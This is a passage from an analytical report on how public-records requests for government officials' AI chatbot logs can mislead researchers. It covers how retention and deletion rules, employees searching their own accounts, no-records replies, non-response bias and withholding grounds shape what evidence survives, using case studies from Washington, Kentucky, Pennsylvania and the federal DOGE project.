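| Developing policies, budgets and contracts | 6 years |
| Developing job postings and interview questions; answering complaints | 3 years |
| Developing media releases, work plans and internal reports | 2 years |
| Brainstorming, drafting and editing | None |

Whatever the schedule requires, the county's Copilot Chat deletes conversations after 30 days unless someone copies them elsewhere. If staff chat at a steady rate, a request for two years of logs, like Sanford's, would find only about 4% of them in Copilot. The rest would survive only if staff had saved them. A chat about the wording of a contract could belong in either the first or last row of the table, and it will be deleted unless staff make the effort to save it.

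The record also depends on how staff save the conversation. They can copy each prompt and reply by hand, or use a menu that opens the replies in Word but leaves out the prompts. A researcher who received only the Word file might see a letter refusing an application but not know whether the official had asked the AI for a refusal letter or asked it whether to refuse.

Other public bodies also expect most chats to be short-lived. QChat, the Queensland Government's own chatbot, keeps records for three months and disposes of them after six, according to the government's *Artificial Intelligence and public records*. The University of Washington treats prompts and replies as drafts that staff need to keep only until the drafts have served their purpose. In Indiana, the first AI-written version of a text may be transitory and the final version the only lasting record, according to the Indiana Archives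 and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management*. The US National Archives lets agencies destroy "intermediary" records, which are used to create a later record, once the later record exists. An agency that uses a chat to produce a report could therefore lawfully delete the chat on the day it finishes the report.

These rules remove a lot of drafting from the evidence. Suppose a department's staff have 100 chats, of which 80 delegate drafting and 20 delegate judgment. If a quarter of the drafting chats and three quarters of the judgment chats survive, a request will find 20 drafting chats and 15 judgment chats. Judgment will seem to make up 43% of the department's AI use instead of 20%, even though the request missed five of the judgment chats.

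The bias could also go the other way, because "brainstorming" can include a good deal of judgment. An official who asks a chatbot which of three housing policies is best may well regard the chat as brainstorming. If staff classify most requests for advice this way, records of judgment will be deleted under the rules along with records of drafting. Researchers would need to know how staff apply the categories, and nobody seems to have studied that.

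In Washington State, an agency must produce any record that exists when a request arrives, even if staff were allowed to delete it earlier, according to MRSC. Unlawful destruction can be a crime, and an official can lose their office for it, according to *Chatbot Logs & Record Requests* (Schermetzler, 2025). But records can still be lost if no one switches off automatic deletion in time.

Officials have failed to preserve other kinds of messages. Most of Washington's executive agencies set Microsoft Teams to delete chats after seven days, despite a 2021 warning from the Attorney General's Office about the risks for records requests and lawsuits, according to the Washington Coalition for Open Government's *State review of chat deletions policy has taken place — quietly*. The state later paid $225,000 to settle with plaintiffs who alleged that one agency had deleted messages after someone requested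 them. The Attorney General's Office denied the allegation. In Connecticut, someone requested four years of text messages from the head of the state's human rights commission and got 14 messages. The official had unlinked a personal phone from a work phone, which permanently destroyed the rest, according to Inside Investigator's *FOIC faults CHRO for deletion of cell phone messages*.

### AI that isn't in a chat window

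Some uses of AI never produce a chat. An official might click a button in a word processor to make a paragraph friendlier, or accept a reply that an email program suggests, without typing a prompt. A case-management system might recommend refusing an application and put only the result in the file. A request for chat logs would miss all of these, which include some of the lightest and some of the heaviest uses on the scale of delegation. Contracts and technical documents are a better place to look for automated decisions.

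The software may keep an audit trail, an automatic log of what its users did. Under the federal guidance, an audit trail doesn't become a record merely because the AI system retains it. It would become one if, say, the agency saved part of it to investigate an employee. The most complete account of how an agency uses AI could therefore exist for years without counting as a record.

If a request names one AI product, a switch to another product can look like a drop in AI use. Sanford asked for ChatGPT logs, and by the time he published, Everett was telling staff to use Microsoft Copilot unless they got an exemption. The same request in 2026 might turn up very few new chats from Everett, even if staff were using AI more than before.

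AI sometimes creates records that would not otherwise exist. Coates' Canons gives the example of a county manager who turns on automatic transcription during a video call with a department head. The same conversation in a corridor would have left no record to request.

### Employees who search their own accounts

A records officer may have no central way to search AI chats scattered across employees' accounts with several companies. Seattle tries to avoid this problem by approving only AI tools that can export every prompt and reply. Elsewhere, the officer often has to ask employees to hand over their own chats.

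Some of the logs Sanford received end with the same question to ChatGPT: "How do I export my ChatGPT history?" He thought the employees were probably reacting to a notice about his request. If so, they knew a reporter wanted their chats while they still had full control of them. They could have deleted a thread before exporting the rest, and he could not have detected the deletion from the export.

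At least some employees don't seem to have removed much. The logs include a college student's attempts to pass off AI-written essays, a request for arguments against a boss's political opponent, and the Bellingham employee's plan to exclude a vendor. Anyone removing embarrassing chats before a reporter saw them would surely have started with these. But we can't see what more cautious employees removed, and a cautious person would likely remove a chat in which an official let AI make a difficult decision. Letting employees search their own records therefore probably hides the use of AI for judgment more than its use for drafting.

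Employees may also make honest mistakes, such as forgetting a second account, overlooking another chatbot, or deciding that a chat about a work problem was personal.

Asking employees also takes time. In April 2023 Rose Terse, who files records requests through the website MuckRock, asked the Seattle police for every ChatGPT session that employees had held on city-owned devices since the start of March. In June the department released the chats it had collected from employees so far, and in August it released the rest (Terse 2023, *ChatGPT chat history*). A request that has produced one batch of chats after two months may still be missing many others.

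### What a no-records reply means

Terse sent a similar request to the police in Kent, a city south of Seattle, on 25 July 2023. The city replied the next day that it had made "a diligent and good faith effort" and found nothing. Terse asked how staff had searched for the chats, and noted that other departments had generally needed more than a day to collect theirs. The city reopened the request the day after its first reply, and on 9 August it released chat records, some redacted. *ChatGPT chat history (Kent Police Department)* (Terse, 2023) contains the whole exchange.

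The city's early letters described the subject of the request only as "Police Department Records Request", so staff may not have looked for chats the first time. Without Terse's question, a researcher would have recorded Kent's police as having no ChatGPT records, although a proper search, which took two weeks, found some.

A no-records reply can mean that nobody used AI, that nobody kept the chats, or that nobody found them. Suppose a researcher asks 100 councils for their chatbot chats, and 60 of the councils use chatbots. Of these, 20 kept no chats, 10 kept them but fail to find them, and 30 release them. The researcher gets 70 no-records replies, 40 from councils that don't use chatbots and 30 from councils that do. Treating every such reply as proof that a council doesn't use chatbots would give an estimate of 30% use, when the true figure is 60%.

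The wording of a request can also make a no-records reply ambiguous. In November 2025 Tom Ley of the sports site Defector asked the University of Oregon (2025) for two years of its head football coach's ChatGPT and Copilot histories on school-owned devices, and the university replied that it had no responsive records. The coach may not use chatbots, or may use one on a private phone. DSIT's no-records reply about ministers' government email accounts was just as narrow, and officials used it to refer the requester to Kyle's released chats.

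An appeal doesn't necessarily settle whether the information exists. In the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025), someone challenged the Home Office's statement that it held no information covered by a request about its use of ChatGPT. The ICO accepted the statement "on the civil standard of the balance of probabilities", meaning it thought it more likely than not that the information didn't exist. That is enough to close a complaint, but researchers would be overconfident if they treated every upheld reply as certain.

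Different staff can also give different answers about the same records. The Trump presidential library gave two requesters conflicting replies about whether Donald Trump's direct messages existed, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump DMs don't exist oh wait actually they do*. The foundation couldn't tell whether the cause was a clerical error, a quibble over wording or something more deliberate.

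Staff surveys can catch some of the use that logs miss, but surveys have their own problems. An easy first step is to ask how the search was done, as Terse did. The answer would at least show whether anyone contacted the employees and which accounts and tools were checked.

### Do officials change their habits?

Officials may write different prompts once they know that strangers can read them. After the release of Kyle's prompts, SEC Newgate predicted that it could affect how government figures use chatbots. The prediction is plausible, but it isn't evidence that their use has changed.

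The clearest reported change so far is that Lund now logs in, which produces more records. Sanford told Cascade PBS that after his stories, Snohomish County also began setting up an assembly of about 40 residents to write an AI policy. A policy that required staff to use official accounts would make their chats easier to find. Everett gave security and compatibility as its reasons for moving to Copilot, but the move could also make chats easier or harder to find, depending on how long the city keeps them.

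Lawyers have begun to give advice that would leave fewer records to find. Choi, who cites Sanford's reporting, recommends that California agencies limit their use of AI for sensitive or high-profile communications. Schermetzler responded to the new requests for chat logs in a column for Washington's ports, less than two months after Sanford's first story. Schermetzler advises ports to destroy records when the law allows it and to find out whether their chatbots can stop keeping a history. Schermetzler also urges ports to keep the records they need, so this isn't advice to hide anything, but a port that followed it might have far fewer chats to release a year later.

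Nobody appears to have measured whether officials' chats changed after a disclosure, and it would be hard to do. Spell's history covers nearly two years before Sanford's first story and a year after it. If he asked sensitive questions less often after the story, he might have become more careful, switched to another tool, or had an easier year. If officials do become more careful, I expect requests for advice on contentious decisions to disappear from the logs before routine drafting does, because they are more embarrassing if published.

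Chats that officials wrote before they expected anyone to request them are probably the best evidence of their ordinary habits, but under a 30-day deletion rule, most of those chats no longer exist.

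## Which public bodies answer, and how far can missing answers distort the result?

When researchers send the same request to many public bodies, between 15% and 98% reply. The rate depends heavily on who receives the request and what it asks for, and requests for chat logs resemble those that get few replies. A low response rate biases an estimate only when the bodies that answer use AI differently from those that don't, which statisticians call non-response bias.

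### Requests for routine facts

Clifton-Sprigg and colleagues provide the most reassuring evidence. In March 2017 they asked 47 UK police forces for monthly counts of hate crimes, broken down by type of crime and by the victims' ethnicity and nationality. All but one replied, but about 11% refused to share anything, and others sent figures unusable for the analysis, such as annual totals. In August 2018 the researchers asked 162 universities for anonymised records of staff who had taken maternity leave. Of these, 78% replied, and 91% of those that replied supplied some data, or about 71% of all the universities.

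The researchers then looked for traits that predicted who supplied data. For police forces, they tested size, funding, administrative staff, and the crime rate, population and job market of the area. For universities, they tested size, income, salaries, staff age, league table position and research record. When they included all the traits in the model together, none clearly predicted who supplied data, and they concluded that the data were broadly representative.

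The police results support little of that conclusion, because only about five forces refused outright. If four of the refusals came from the 23 smallest forces and one from the 22 largest, small forces would have refused nearly four times as often as large ones. But even if size made no difference, a gap at least that big would appear by chance about a third of the time. The gap would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance only if all five refusals came from the same half.

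The universities allow a better test. In the simpler models, universities with younger staff and higher academic salaries were more likely to reply, but both patterns disappeared once the researchers controlled for research record and league table position. These controls help explain why some universities replied, but they don't make the replies representative. If universities with younger staff reply more often, whatever the reason, the replies over-represent young staff, who are the most likely to take maternity leave.

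The most useful check found that police forces in areas with more hate crime were no more or less likely to answer, so missing answers probably didn't skew the researchers' measure of hate crime. They could check this because the police already publish overall crime figures. Councils publish no comparable figures on chatbot use, so a study of chat logs can't repeat the test.

Hospitals also answered most requests. For *Digital Capability, Open-Source Use, and Interoperability Standards Within the National Health Service*, Bennion, Spencer and colleagues (2025) asked all 226 NHS trusts in England about their software teams, and 191 (84.5%) answered. Another 23 acknowledged the request but never answered it, and only two refused on the grounds that answering would take too long. Eleven of the 14 questions needed little more than a yes or no.

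In all these cases, public bodies could answer without reading through anyone's correspondence, and most had little to fear from the answer. To answer a request for two years of chats, they would have to read through the chats, and more of them would have reason to fear the answer.

### Requests that officials may want to refuse

Fisman, Malatinszky and Yegen studied much more contentious requests in *Electoral Incentives and Government Transparency* (2025). They collected all 99,396 requests filed through MuckRock between 2010 and September 2024, and set aside the third that went to federal agencies. MuckRock's users often send one request to many agencies, so the researchers could compare how different places treated the same request from the same person.

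In one group, a requester asked state prison departments for their death penalty procedures. Twenty-six departments clearly either released records or refused. Ten released them, including some manuals that were dozens of pages long. Most of the others cited confidentiality, while Tennessee refused because the requester lived in Massachusetts.

Agencies refused more often in states where more officials had been convicted of corruption. Among requests that ended in release or refusal, agencies refused 24% in the more corrupt half of the states and 15% in the less corrupt half. The pattern held in a comparison limited to identical requests. In that comparison, the strength of a state's records law on paper didn't predict refusals, so a researcher can't correct for differences between states by reading their statutes.

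Arkansas, Delaware, Kentucky, Tennessee and Virginia limit their public records laws to residents, and agencies there were about 24 percentage points more likely to refuse an identical request. A national study that requests chat logs from one address could lose much of its evidence from those five states for a reason unrelated to AI.

Fisman and colleagues also looked at requests filed in the six months before an election for governor or mayor. They counted a request as failed if the agency refused it or answered too late, and 36.78% of the 4,269 requests in this part of the study failed. On average, an approaching election made no difference. In the most corrupt quarter of states, it raised the failure rate by 11.1 percentage points; elsewhere, the rate fell, if anything. The date a researcher sends requests can therefore affect which places end up in the sample.

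The 36.78% excludes requests that ended in any other way, which are very common. The full set of state and local requests breaks down as follows.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of 67,810 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency released the records | 29,531 | 44% |
| Agency refused | 6,058 | 9% |
| Agency said it had no such records | 15,395 | 23% |
| Anything else, such as unpaid fees, partial release or no answer | 16,826 | 25% |

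No-records replies outnumbered refusals by more than two to one. MuckRock warns its users that agencies sometimes say they have no records when the requester knows they do. A study that looked only at refusals would miss most of the requests that produced no records.

Corruption predicted refusals, and it affects whether a body wants to avoid scrutiny. Size and funding, the sort of traits that Clifton-Sprigg and colleagues tested, have little to do with that. But these results don't show that an agency with something to hide in a particular file refuses to release it. The corruption figures describe whole states and date from 1976 to 2002. More than a third of the requests in the comparison also went to police departments, which often have legal grounds to refuse.

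### What the field experiments found

Other researchers have sent requests as experiments, randomly varying one feature to measure its effect. Worthy, John and Vannoni, in *Transparency at the Parish Pump*, emailed 4,312 English parish councils in June 2015. Parishes are the lowest tier of local government, and many have only a part-time clerk. The researchers asked for an organisation chart, which could be just a list of councillors and their roles. Half the emails were formal FOI requests, and the other half stated that they were not.

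Parishes replied to 20.6% of the formal requests and 9.2% of the informal ones. Only about 9% of those that received a formal request sent the chart. Nearly four in five did not answer a legally binding request for something harmless, probably because clerks were busy or the email never reached them. Silence from a small council is therefore very weak evidence that it has something to hide.

Worthy and colleagues found in several of their models that town councils, which are generally larger than other parishes, gave fuller answers. They concluded that a council's size made little difference, which is fair as a description of the effect of citing the law, since that effect didn't clearly vary with size. But a study of AI would have to account for larger councils giving fuller answers, because a council with more staff is more likely to have at least one person who uses a chatbot.

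When researchers repeated the experiment with Dutch municipalities, which are much bigger organisations than English parishes, about 77% replied. Formal requests again did better than informal ones, according to *Response, awareness and requester identity in FOI law* (Cicatiello, De Simone and colleagues, 2024). In their own experiment, Cicatiello and colleagues asked the 307 Italian municipalities with more than 30,000 inhabitants how many identity cards they had issued in 2018. About 60% gave a complete answer and 29% never replied.

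The amount of material requested also affects whether public bodies answer. In an experiment with 800 randomly chosen Slovak cities, 47.5% supplied the records, according to the Brechner FOI Project's *Study* (2025). When the request didn't mention the law, 53% of cities answered a small request but only 23% answered a large one. Mentioning the law raised those figures to 66% for small requests and 48% for large ones.

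The closest parallel to a request for chat logs is an experiment in North Carolina, in which researchers asked 40 of the state's 100 counties for three months of emails. Eight complied. The researchers then asked the other 60, and told half of them which eight counties had complied. Collins reports in *How the Pressure to Conform Could Make Governments More Transparent* that 35% of the counties that got this message released emails, compared with 21% of those that didn't. The message had a stronger effect on counties that bordered one of the eight.

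In *Transparency by Conformity*, ben-Aaron, Denny and colleagues write that earlier research had treated governments as if each decided alone. If officials copy their neighbours, one early decision to release or refuse chat logs could spread through a region. Sixty answers would then contain less information than sixty independent ones, and a study could be missing whole regions.

| Bodies asked | Records requested | Result |
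|---|---|---|
| 47 UK police forces | Hate crime counts | 98% replied |
| 226 NHS trusts | Facts about software teams | 84.5% answered |
| 162 UK universities | Maternity leave data | 78% replied |
| Dutch municipalities | Organisation chart | 77% replied |
| 307 Italian municipalities | Number of identity cards issued | 71% replied |
| 800 Slovak cities | Records on referendums and staff | 47.5% supplied records |
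| 40 North Carolina counties | Three months of emails | 20% supplied records |
| 4,312 English parishes | Organisation chart | 15% replied |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a reply may contain no records. Still, officials seem to answer most readily when they work for a large organisation and can take the answer from a database. They usually can't get chat logs that way. Transformer's requests for chats about lawmaking had an even lower yield than the North Carolina emails, although many of the searches were still running.

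### Does it matter who asks?

Public bodies are mostly supposed to treat all requesters alike, but experiments give mixed evidence on whether they do. Fisman and colleagues cite one study in Mexico and one in the United States in which a requester's elite connections or political donations made no difference to the response rate. In Brazil, researchers sent requests under several identities. A woman who mentioned her PhD programme got answers to 73% of her requests, compared with 57% for a woman who mentioned no institution. The gap for men was only three percentage points, according to Cicatiello and colleagues.

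The Italian experiment had the most awkward result for anyone planning a national study. The same lawyer sent every request, but some cited the FOI law, some included the lawyer's title in the signature, and others did both or neither.

| Request | Full answers, North | Full answers, South | No reply, North | No reply, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 61% | 28% | 16% |
| Signed by a lawyer | 69% | 50% | 24% | 41% |
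| Cited the law | 77% | 45% | 18% | 48% |
| Both | 71% | 50% | 20% | 43% |

Requests that showed signs of legal knowledge brought more full answers in the North and more silence in the South. As a result, the South looks more open than the North when the request is plain, but less open with any other type. Only around 75 municipalities across the whole country received each type of request, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Cicatiello and colleagues found that differences in corruption accounted for much of the contrast. They suggest that officials in more corrupt places see a knowledgeable requester as a source of trouble and try to put the request off.

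Using identical wording everywhere therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If researchers sent every Italian city the same carefully drafted legal request for chat logs, they might receive far more from the North than from the South, even if officials in both used chatbots equally. Combining logs that a reporter obtained in one place with logs that an academic obtained in another could cause the same problem.

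### How large can the bias be?

The size of the bias follows from simple algebra. Suppose a study wants to know what share of public bodies use AI to draft documents. Let *r* be the share of bodies that answer, *p*₁ the share of those that use AI for drafting, and *p*₀ the share of the silent bodies that do. The true share is

*p* = *r* *p*₁ + (1 − *r*) *p*₀.

A researcher who ignores the silent bodies will report *p*₁. Subtracting the true share from this gives

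bias = *p*₁ − *p* = (1 − *r*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

The bias equals the share of bodies that don't answer multiplied by the difference in AI use between those that answer and those that don't. When 98% answer, as with the police forces, the bias can't exceed two percentage points, even if every body that answers uses AI and none of the others do. If only 20% answer, a ten-point difference between the groups produces a bias of eight points.

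In the first section's example of 1,000 councils, 64% replied. Chatbots were used by 25% of the councils that replied and 67% of those that didn't, so the formula gives a bias of 0.36 × (0.25 − 0.67), or about −15 percentage points.

A researcher knows *r* and *p*₁ but not *p*₀, and more requests of the same kind won't help them find it. They can still calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values the true share could take. Suppose someone asks 120 public bodies for chat logs, 30 answer, and the records from 24 of those show AI drafting. The naive estimate is 24 out of 30, or 80%.

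If none of the 90 silent bodies uses AI for drafting, the true share is 24 out of 120, or 20%. If all 90 do, it is 114 out of 120, or 95%. The records alone therefore show only that the true share lies between 20% and 95%.

The distance between the bounds is always 1 − *r*, here 75 points. Asking 1,200 bodies and getting 300 answers would leave it unchanged. The usual margin of error for 30 answers would be much narrower, about 14 points either way, but it is valid only if the 30 bodies are a random sample of the 120.

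Even the upper bound assumes that the six answers without AI drafting are correct. If those six bodies replied that they had no records, some may have lost their chats or failed to find them. The upper bound would then rise to 100%, but the lower bound would stay at 20% because a genuine chat proves that someone used AI.

Bounds on the share of *threads* can be even wider. Here *r* is the share of all threads that the researcher received, and the 30 bodies that answered might hold only a tenth of all threads. In that case, if 20% of the released threads delegate judgment, the share among all threads could be anything from 2% to 92%.

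### How plausible are the extremes?

The bounds are hard to dispute, but they are too wide to be much use to someone who needs a single estimate. To narrow them, a researcher has to assume how much more or less willing public bodies that use AI are to answer than those that don't.

Let *a* be the chance that a body answers the request if it uses AI for drafting, and *b* the chance if it doesn't. Among the bodies that answer, the ratio of users to non-users is the true ratio multiplied by *a*/*b*. In the example, the ratio among bodies that answered is 24 to 6, or 4 to 1. If users are twice as likely to answer as non-users, the true ratio is 2 to 1 and the true share of users is 67%. If they are half as likely, the true ratio is 8 to 1 and the true share is 89%.

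The true share could be as low as 20% only if all 24 users answered but just 6 of the 96 non-users did, which would make users 16 times as likely to answer. That seems far-fetched. The share could be as high as 95% only if all 6 non-users answered but just 24 of the 114 users did, which would make non-users nearly five times as likely to answer. This is more plausible, because a body without any chats can answer in one sentence.

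The experiments give some idea of how large such differences can be. None measured the effect of AI use, so the next table applies their ratios to the example only as an illustration.

| Borrowed difference | Chance of AI users answering, relative to non-users | True share |
|---|---|---|
| More and less corrupt US states (76% and 85% of clearly resolved requests granted) | 0.89 | 82% |
| Lawyer's request and plain request in southern Italy (59% and 84% got a reply) | 0.70 | 85% |
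| Large and small requests in Slovakia (23% and 53% answered) | 0.43 | 90% |
| The Slovak difference in reverse | 2.3 | 63% |

If AI use affected answers only as much as state corruption affects refusals, the naive 80% would be nearly right. The amount of work involved could matter more. A request for chat logs takes little work for a council that has none and a lot for one that has thousands, so the Slovak figures may be the most relevant. If the true ratio lies between the Slovak difference and its reverse, the share is between 63% and 90%. That range is much more useful than 20% to 95%, but it comes from the assumption, not from the 120 requests.

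### Why reweighting may not help

Researchers often try to correct for non-response by reweighting. If large cities answer more often than small ones, each small city that answers gets extra weight, so that the weighted sample matches the actual mix of city sizes.

Suppose 40 of the 120 bodies are large and 80 are small. Twenty large bodies answer, and 18 of them (90%) show AI drafting. Ten small bodies answer, and six of them (60%) show it. The total is still 24 out of 30, or 80%. Small bodies make up two thirds of the population but only one third of the answers, so reweighting lowers the estimate to 70%.

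This correction works if, among bodies of the same size, those that answer use AI as often as those that don't. That won't be true if a body's use of AI affects its willingness to release records. Here are two possible populations of 120 bodies that would produce exactly the same answers.

| | Users in the population | Users that answer | Non-users in the population | Non-users that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
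| **Users are keen to share** | | | | |
| Large | 24 | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| Small | 24 | 6 | 56 | 4 |
| **Users are reluctant to share** | | | | |
| Large | 38 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Small | 72 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The true share is 40% (48 of 120) in the first population and 92% (110 of 120) in the second, but the reweighted estimate is 70% for both. Reweighting moves the estimate slightly closer to the truth in the first case and further from it in the second. A researcher can't tell from the 30 answers which population they came from.

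Adding state, budget and political party to the weights wouldn't solve this unless those traits accounted for the whole link between AI use and willingness to answer. Clifton-Sprigg and colleagues recommend comparing responders with non-responders on observable traits, which is worth doing because a large difference would be a warning. But in the example, a researcher could match the two groups perfectly on size and still get an estimate that is 30 points too high or 22 points too low.

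### Do AI users hide or share?

Officials who rely heavily on AI may be embarrassed if residents learn that a chatbot wrote the sympathetic reply to their letter, or that a manager asked it whom to hire. The people who handle a records request often work for the officials it could embarrass. In 2017 a television station asked Atlanta's water department for billing records on properties owned by the mayor and the mayor's brother. The mayor's press secretary told staff to be "as unhelpful as possible", according to Fisman and colleagues, and the city complied only after the station threatened to sue. If officials treat requests for chat logs the same way, the heaviest users will be missing from the data and estimates of AI use will be too low.

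Public bodies that use AI heavily could also be missing from the results for reasons other than embarrassment. They have more chats to export, read and redact, so in the UK, requests to them are more likely to exceed the cost limit.

Other officials, like Peter Kyle and Lee Spell, talk openly about using AI. Officials who see using AI as good management have less reason to fight a records request. If such officials are common among the heaviest users, estimates of government AI use based on the released logs will be too high.

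Good administration could have the same effect. Selin and Butcher (2024) write that records laws "have little effect without a strong administrative apparatus". A city with a capable technology department may adopt AI sooner and also be better at exporting chats. A parish with one part-time clerk may not use AI and may also lack the time to answer the request.

Both kinds of bias could occur in the same study. A city might readily release hundreds of threads about polishing emails but resist releasing the few in which a manager asked for advice on dismissing someone. Researchers would then overestimate the share of cities that use AI and underestimate how much judgment they delegate to it.

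The result also depends on which replies a study counts as answers. Bodies that don't use AI can easily reply that they have no records, so a study that counts these replies probably makes AI use look too rare. If a study includes only bodies that released chats, every body in the sample uses AI, so the study can't estimate the share that do. Most published accounts of successful requests cover only bodies that released chats.

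Nobody seems to have measured whether using AI makes a public body more or less likely to answer. Missing answers could plausibly make the estimated share of bodies that use AI either too high or too low. They seem more likely to cause an underestimate of how much officials delegate judgment to AI, because chats that show such delegation are more embarrassing and easier to justify withholding.

### The first answers to arrive

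Sanford focused on Bellingham and Everett because they answered fastest and most fully. Reporters have to publish at some point, but early answers can differ from later ones.

In the MuckRock data, the median no-records reply arrived after 16 days, the median release after 27 and the median refusal after 28, according to Fisman and colleagues. An early count will therefore tend to include too large a share of no-records replies. Suppose 100 councils receive a request, 60 of them have chats, and all 100 will eventually answer correctly. After three weeks, 30 of the 40 councils without chats have said so, but only 15 of the 60 with chats have released anything. AI use appears to be 15 out of 45, or 33%, when the true figure is 60%.

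Some fast no-records replies are also wrong, as the one-day reply from Kent's police was. If careless searches are quicker than careful ones, early replies will contain more mistakes than later ones, as well as more replies from bodies that don't use AI.

Public bodies with the fewest chats to release should usually finish first, since they have less to redact, so early releases would come mostly from light users. Bellingham and Everett, however, responded quickly and still produced many records. They may have had better systems, or been more relaxed about what the chats contained. The two cities may also not be typical of those that Sanford asked, because choosing cities for the fullness of their response favours places with a lot of chats to release.

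How quickly agencies answer doesn't seem to depend much on traits that researchers can easily look up. Fisman and colleagues found no link between how long agencies took and their state's corruption, income or population, and none of the traits that Clifton-Sprigg and colleagues tested predicted late answers. Researchers who stop early therefore can't correct for the late answers they miss by adjusting for those traits. Waiting longer would capture more of these answers, but some requests never get one. Of the 2,422 MuckRock requests that agencies had not acknowledged by September 2024, most were more than two years old.

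## What do refusals and redactions remove from the evidence?

A public body that answers a request can still withhold the chats, in whole or in part. Most of the bodies known to have done so argued that the chats were drafts, notes or internal deliberation. That description fits a chat in which someone seeks advice on a decision better than one in which they want a friendlier email.

### The grounds for withholding

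Laws differ in their wording, but the grounds that officials have used or could use against chat logs are much the same everywhere.

| Ground | Reason for it | Chats it is likely to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative material | Officials advise each other more frankly in private | Requests for options and recommendations |
| Notes and working papers | Half-formed thoughts are not the body's position | Almost anything typed before a document was finished |
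| Legal privilege | Clients need to speak freely to their lawyers | Lawsuits, contracts, draft laws |
| Personal data | Residents and staff have a right to privacy | Replies to residents, hiring, discipline |
| Security | Details could help an attacker | Computer code, emergency plans |
| Police investigations | Disclosure could spoil a case | Case summaries, reports |
| Cost | Staff have other work to do | Any chats, if there are enough of them |

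The Washington cities used a couple of the narrower grounds. Sanford found that they had blacked out details of an active police investigation and computer code for tracking homeless encampments. Melissa Melewsky, a lawyer for Pennsylvania's news media association, told WPSU that many states open some of the records once an investigation ends. In those states, a researcher who asks again a year later may get more.

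No court has ruled on whether legal privilege covers a public official's chats with AI, but two federal courts reached opposite results on private litigants' chats on the same day in February 2026. A May briefing from the National Association of Attorneys General describes both cases (NAAG (2026)). Bradley Heppner, who faced fraud charges, had used the free version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude to outline a defence and then sent the results to a lawyer. Judge Jed Rakoff held that these documents were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to disclose what users type, and no lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude. Sohyon Warner, who was suing an employer without a lawyer, had prepared court filings with ChatGPT. The court protected those chats as work product, meaning material prepared for litigation. It added that Warner had not given up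 the protection by typing into ChatGPT, because ChatGPT is a tool and not a person.

A city attorney preparing for trial on a secure, city-owned system would have a fairly good claim to privilege, while a manager drafting an ordinance on a free account would have a much weaker one. Even so, some of the governments that refused Transformer's request cited legal privilege for chats about lawmaking.

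### Kentucky and Pennsylvania

In September 2025 Josh Wood asked Louisville's metro government for the ChatGPT histories of everyone in the mayor's office since January. The city refused, and in November the Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025) upheld the refusal. The decision classed prompts as notes, like jottings on a yellow pad. It classed replies as preliminary drafts because Louisville's AI policy requires a human to review whatever a chatbot produces, so no reply can itself be the city's final version.

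Wood argued that a chat stops being preliminary once the city adopts the result. But in Kentucky a first draft stays exempt permanently, on the theory that officials adopt the final version and reject the earlier drafts. By this logic, a chatbot reply that an employee pasted unchanged into an ordinance would probably still be exempt, as long as somebody was supposed to read it first.

A footnote leaves open whether a chatbot's reply could be a final record under a different policy. Employees don't always follow policies, as Everett's unlabelled letters showed. If someone in the Louisville mayor's office sent out a chatbot's reply without reading it, the ruling's reasoning would not cover it. The chats are the best evidence of whether this happened, and the city may withhold them. The ruling relies on the city's own description of how staff use ChatGPT and doesn't mention anyone at the attorney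 general's office reading a chat.

Wood had 30 days to take the case to a circuit court, and no court appears to have reviewed it. A year later, the attorney general's office again upheld the same exemption, for notes and drafts at the University of Kentucky (*26-ORD-507*, 2026), though that case didn't involve AI.

Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records reached a similar result in early 2026, when it largely sided with the governor's office against the broadcaster WITF. WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* explains that the state, like Louisville, allows generative AI only for drafts that an employee then reviews. The governor's office described the chats as "research and initial drafting". If every employee follows the rule, most AI use could be exempt from disclosure. Melewsky pointed out that the ruling does not automatically exempt every chat,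 since each one is public until an agency proves otherwise. No court appears to have ruled on this case either.

WITF did get one chat log. An employee asked ChatGPT to summarise an article about land use reform, then asked for more detail and whether other states had succeeded with the idea. ChatGPT gave a glowing account of California, Oregon and Washington. The governor's Housing Action Plan later used similar language about zoning and parking. The administration said the chat "did not meaningfully influence decision-making", and housing advocates often propose the same reforms, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the chat influenced the plan. Because the employee is anonymous, it is also impossible to check whether they worked on the plan.

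The log's date is also doubtful. WPSU places it in a pilot programme that ran during 2024 but names the model as ChatGPT 5.2, and OpenAI did not launch GPT-5 until August 2025. The pilot had 175 participants. If each had one chat a week for 50 weeks, there would have been 8,750 chats, and a single released log can't represent that many.

The reasoning in both states gives public bodies an incentive to word their AI policies carefully. *"Preliminary" by Policy?* advises Kentucky agencies that want to release only finished documents to write policies that require human review and define chatbot use as help with drafting. NAAG gives state lawyers nearly the opposite advice, to warn staff in the policy that their logs may become public. If two cities used ChatGPT in the same way, one might release everything and the other nothing because of a sentence in its policy.

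### The housing department, DOGE and Colorado Springs

The federal dispute concerns much more consequential uses of AI. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office that President Trump created to cut spending and regulation, used AI to pick out housing rules for repeal. Democracy Forward, a nonprofit that litigates against the administration, requested the records. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) withheld over 100 documents, according to Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation. HUD claimed the deliberative exemption for AI prompts and for "deliberative AI input". It also cited the presidential communications privilege for some records, probably because they involved DOGE's main office. DOGE also refused a request for its prompts, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition.

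HUD did release other records about the same project, including a presentation on SweetREX, DOGE's tool for finding rules to eliminate. FedScoop reports that the presentation described elimination to HUD's legal and policy staff as "the default case", based on the tool's recommendations. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* describes an email sending staff spreadsheets of clauses that "the system" had marked for complete or partial removal. The email doesn't call the system AI, but Democracy Forward infers that it was.

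These records are better evidence of delegated judgment than most chat logs. They describe a process in which software recommends repeal and an employee has to object to stop it, which is close to the fifth step on the scale of delegation, deciding subject to a check. They don't show how often employees objected. To find that out, a researcher would need the spreadsheets as staff returned them. The withheld prompts could show how much the people who ran the tool had decided before it read any rules.

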